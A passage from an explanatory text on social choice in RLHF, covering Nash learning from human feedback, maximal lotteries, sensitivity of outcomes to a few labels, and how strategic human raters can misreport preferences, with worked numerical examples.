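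The drawback of a method that uses only the direction of each majority is that 51 percent counts as much as unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that any such method based on weighted sums of features must violate Pareto optimality in some case. They construct a different rule that satisfies both of their conditions. It is based on Copeland scores, with unanimous preferences as a constraint.

### Answering with a mixture

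Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game instead of forcing a cycle into a ranking. Two players each submit a response, and a randomly chosen rater decides which is better. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture of responses that no single response can beat on average. Such a mixture always exists, even when preferences form a cycle.

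In the earlier electorate, 40 percent have the ranking abc, 35 percent bca and 25 percent cab. Majorities of 65, 75 and 60 percent prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The Borda count puts b first, so strong optimisation of a reward model would produce b every time, although 65 percent prefer a. The equilibrium mixture gives a, b and c with probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 percent. Against a rival answer that is always a, the mixture wins 50 percent of the time when it gives a (a tie counts as half a win), 35 percent when it gives b and 60 percent when it gives c. The weighted average is exactly 50 percent, and the same is true against b and c.

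When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives that response, which is blue in the five-person example. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning implements maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. They also cite a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that this is the only rule based on lotteries that satisfies adapted versions of Arrow's main conditions. On this view, Arrow's theorem is an obstacle only if the answer must be a single fixed ranking.

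Nicholas Miller made a related argument in 1983, that cycles protect minorities because the losers of one vote may win the next. The earlier example of three blocs with 59, 26 and 15 percent of the population supports his point, since its majority preferences contain no cycle and the two smaller blocs get nothing. In the 40-35-25 electorate, by contrast, each bloc sometimes gets its favourite from the mixture.

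Miller's argument depends on repeated votes and changing coalitions, but developers fit a reward model once and then apply it to millions of conversations. If training leads to b every time, the cycle gives the losing blocs no protection until developers collect new feedback. A mixture does better, but its shares are not proportional to the sizes of the blocs. The bloc that prefers b has 35 percent of the population but gets its favourite only 20 percent of the time, while the smaller bloc that prefers c gets its favourite 30 percent of the time. A 45 percent minority facing a united majority gets no protection.

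If a cycle arises only by chance, because of which raters took part, a mixture reflects that chance rather than a real division of opinion. This does little harm if the responses are almost equally good, but it is undesirable if one of them is factually wrong.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, raise three further objections to Nash learning. It gives everything to a response with even the slightest majority, a group can gain more from misreporting than its size would justify, and extra support can reduce a response's share of the mixture. The last two can occur together. Suppose the rankings are abc (40 percent), bca (30), cab (20) and cba (10). The equilibrium is 50 percent a, 25 percent b and 25 percent c. If half of the cba voters report cab instead, the majority for a over b rises from 60 to 65 percent, but a's share falls to 44 percent and c's rises to 33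 percent. These voters like c best and a least, so they gain from both changes.

The mixture is so easy to exploit because each response's share in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two, so raising a against b increases the share of c.

Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite to get a share close to the group's size. Choosing a random person's favourite would do this exactly, but pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to do so. Every pair is tied if half the raters have the ranking abc and half cba, and also if half have bac and half cab, but b is nobody's favourite in the first case and half the raters' favourite in the second. Kim and colleagues' method therefore estimates which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons and bases the mixture on them.

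### How few labels can change the answer

The objection about slight majorities also applies to reward models. Suppose 505 of 1,000 raters prefer a to b. If six of them had chosen b instead, b would lead 501 to 499. The table below shows how often the trained model would then answer a, assuming it gave both responses with equal probability before training.

| Method | 505 prefer a | 499 prefer a |
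|---|---|---|
| Reward model, s = 1 | 50.5% | 49.9% |
| Reward model, s = 100 | 88% | 40% |
| Nash equilibrium | 100% | 0% |

Leads this small are common when two responses are equally good. If 1,000 raters choose at random, the lead is at most ten votes about 27 percent of the time. Changing six labels could then reverse the order, but the error does raters little harm on average because the responses are almost equally popular. A reversal matters more when people have strong and opposing views, since changing a few labels can move the answer from one side to the other. Kim and colleagues' argument and this calculation are both theoretical, and neither measures how sensitive the ranking of actual responses or models is.

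Besides a close margin, labels about a third option can make the result sensitive. In the five-person example, ten of the fifteen labels concern green, which nobody ranks first, and changing two of those would put blue above red. This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Raters who misreport

Two of blue's three supporters can change the result by claiming to prefer green to red. Red's Borda count falls from 7 to 5, blue's stays at 6 and green's rises to 4, so blue gets the highest score. The Borda count is vulnerable to the same strategy, called burying, in elections.

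Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect can be much worse. They study methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then train the system to maximise a combination of them. For one such method, they construct a case in which a single strategic rater reduces the group's average satisfaction almost to zero. This rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that has no value to anyone.

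A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction by at least

(n − 1)/n,

where n is the number of raters and satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. For three raters this is two thirds, and for a hundred it is 99 percent. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only methods that follow one rater or choose between two fixed options.

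Following one rater can make average satisfaction far lower than it could be. Suppose she values a at 1 and b at 0.99, while everyone else values a at 0 and b at 1. The method chooses a, for an average satisfaction of 1/n, although b would give almost 1. Drawing the rater at random can do just as badly. If each rater values a different option at 1 that everyone else values at 0, and all of them value the same compromise at 0.99, the average is again 1/n instead of 0.99.

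These cases require very particular preferences. When raters broadly agree, little is lost by following any one of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median, which one rater's exaggeration can hardly move. If each rater makes enough comparisons, and under additional assumptions about which behaviours the system can learn, the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

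A more favourable result comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels without recording who gave them, approaches a strategyproof rule under three conditions:

- Each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of fixed features.
- Each label depends only on which response the rater prefers, and not on how strongly.
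- The trained system faces the same distribution of two-way choices as the raters did.

In this limit, the system's average effect on each person is the same as if it picked a rater at random for each choice and followed her stated preference. A rater who misreports her preference can only make the response she likes less more likely.

The equation for win rates shows how this result fits with the burying example. Suppose the system repeatedly chooses between two random colours with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. If blue's supporters claim to prefer green to red, blue's average win rate stays at 60 percent, because no label about blue has changed. Green wins more often and red less often, which is worse for blue's supporters. Misreporting helps them only if training pushes the system towards the colour with the highest score, which is now blue because red's win rate has fallen below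 60 percent. The favourable result therefore applies to systems that reproduce the raters' choices, but not to those that developers optimise strongly to produce the top-scoring response.

Following a random rater is strategyproof, but in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting it can be arbitrarily worse than the best compromise. In four datasets of people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, they found that it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable satisfaction. Some of the 2,387 people who had judged AI responses were still worse off than if the system had chosen at random, as some were under ordinary RLHF.

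Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a limit in which misreporting never benefits a rater. Neither group estimates how often raters can gain in typical data. In a small idealised case, the profiles can be counted directly. Three raters rank three responses, developers always choose the response with the highest Borda count, and ties go to the alphabetically first. At least one rater can gain by misreporting in 51 of the 216 profiles (23.6 percent). Under plurality the count is 36, and 12 profiles contain a majority cycle.

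This figure assumes random preferences, complete comparisons and a rater who knows how the others answered. Paid raters usually don't know the others' answers and may not care which response wins. An organised group with a shared aim is a more plausible threat, since its members can coordinate without knowing everyone else's answers.
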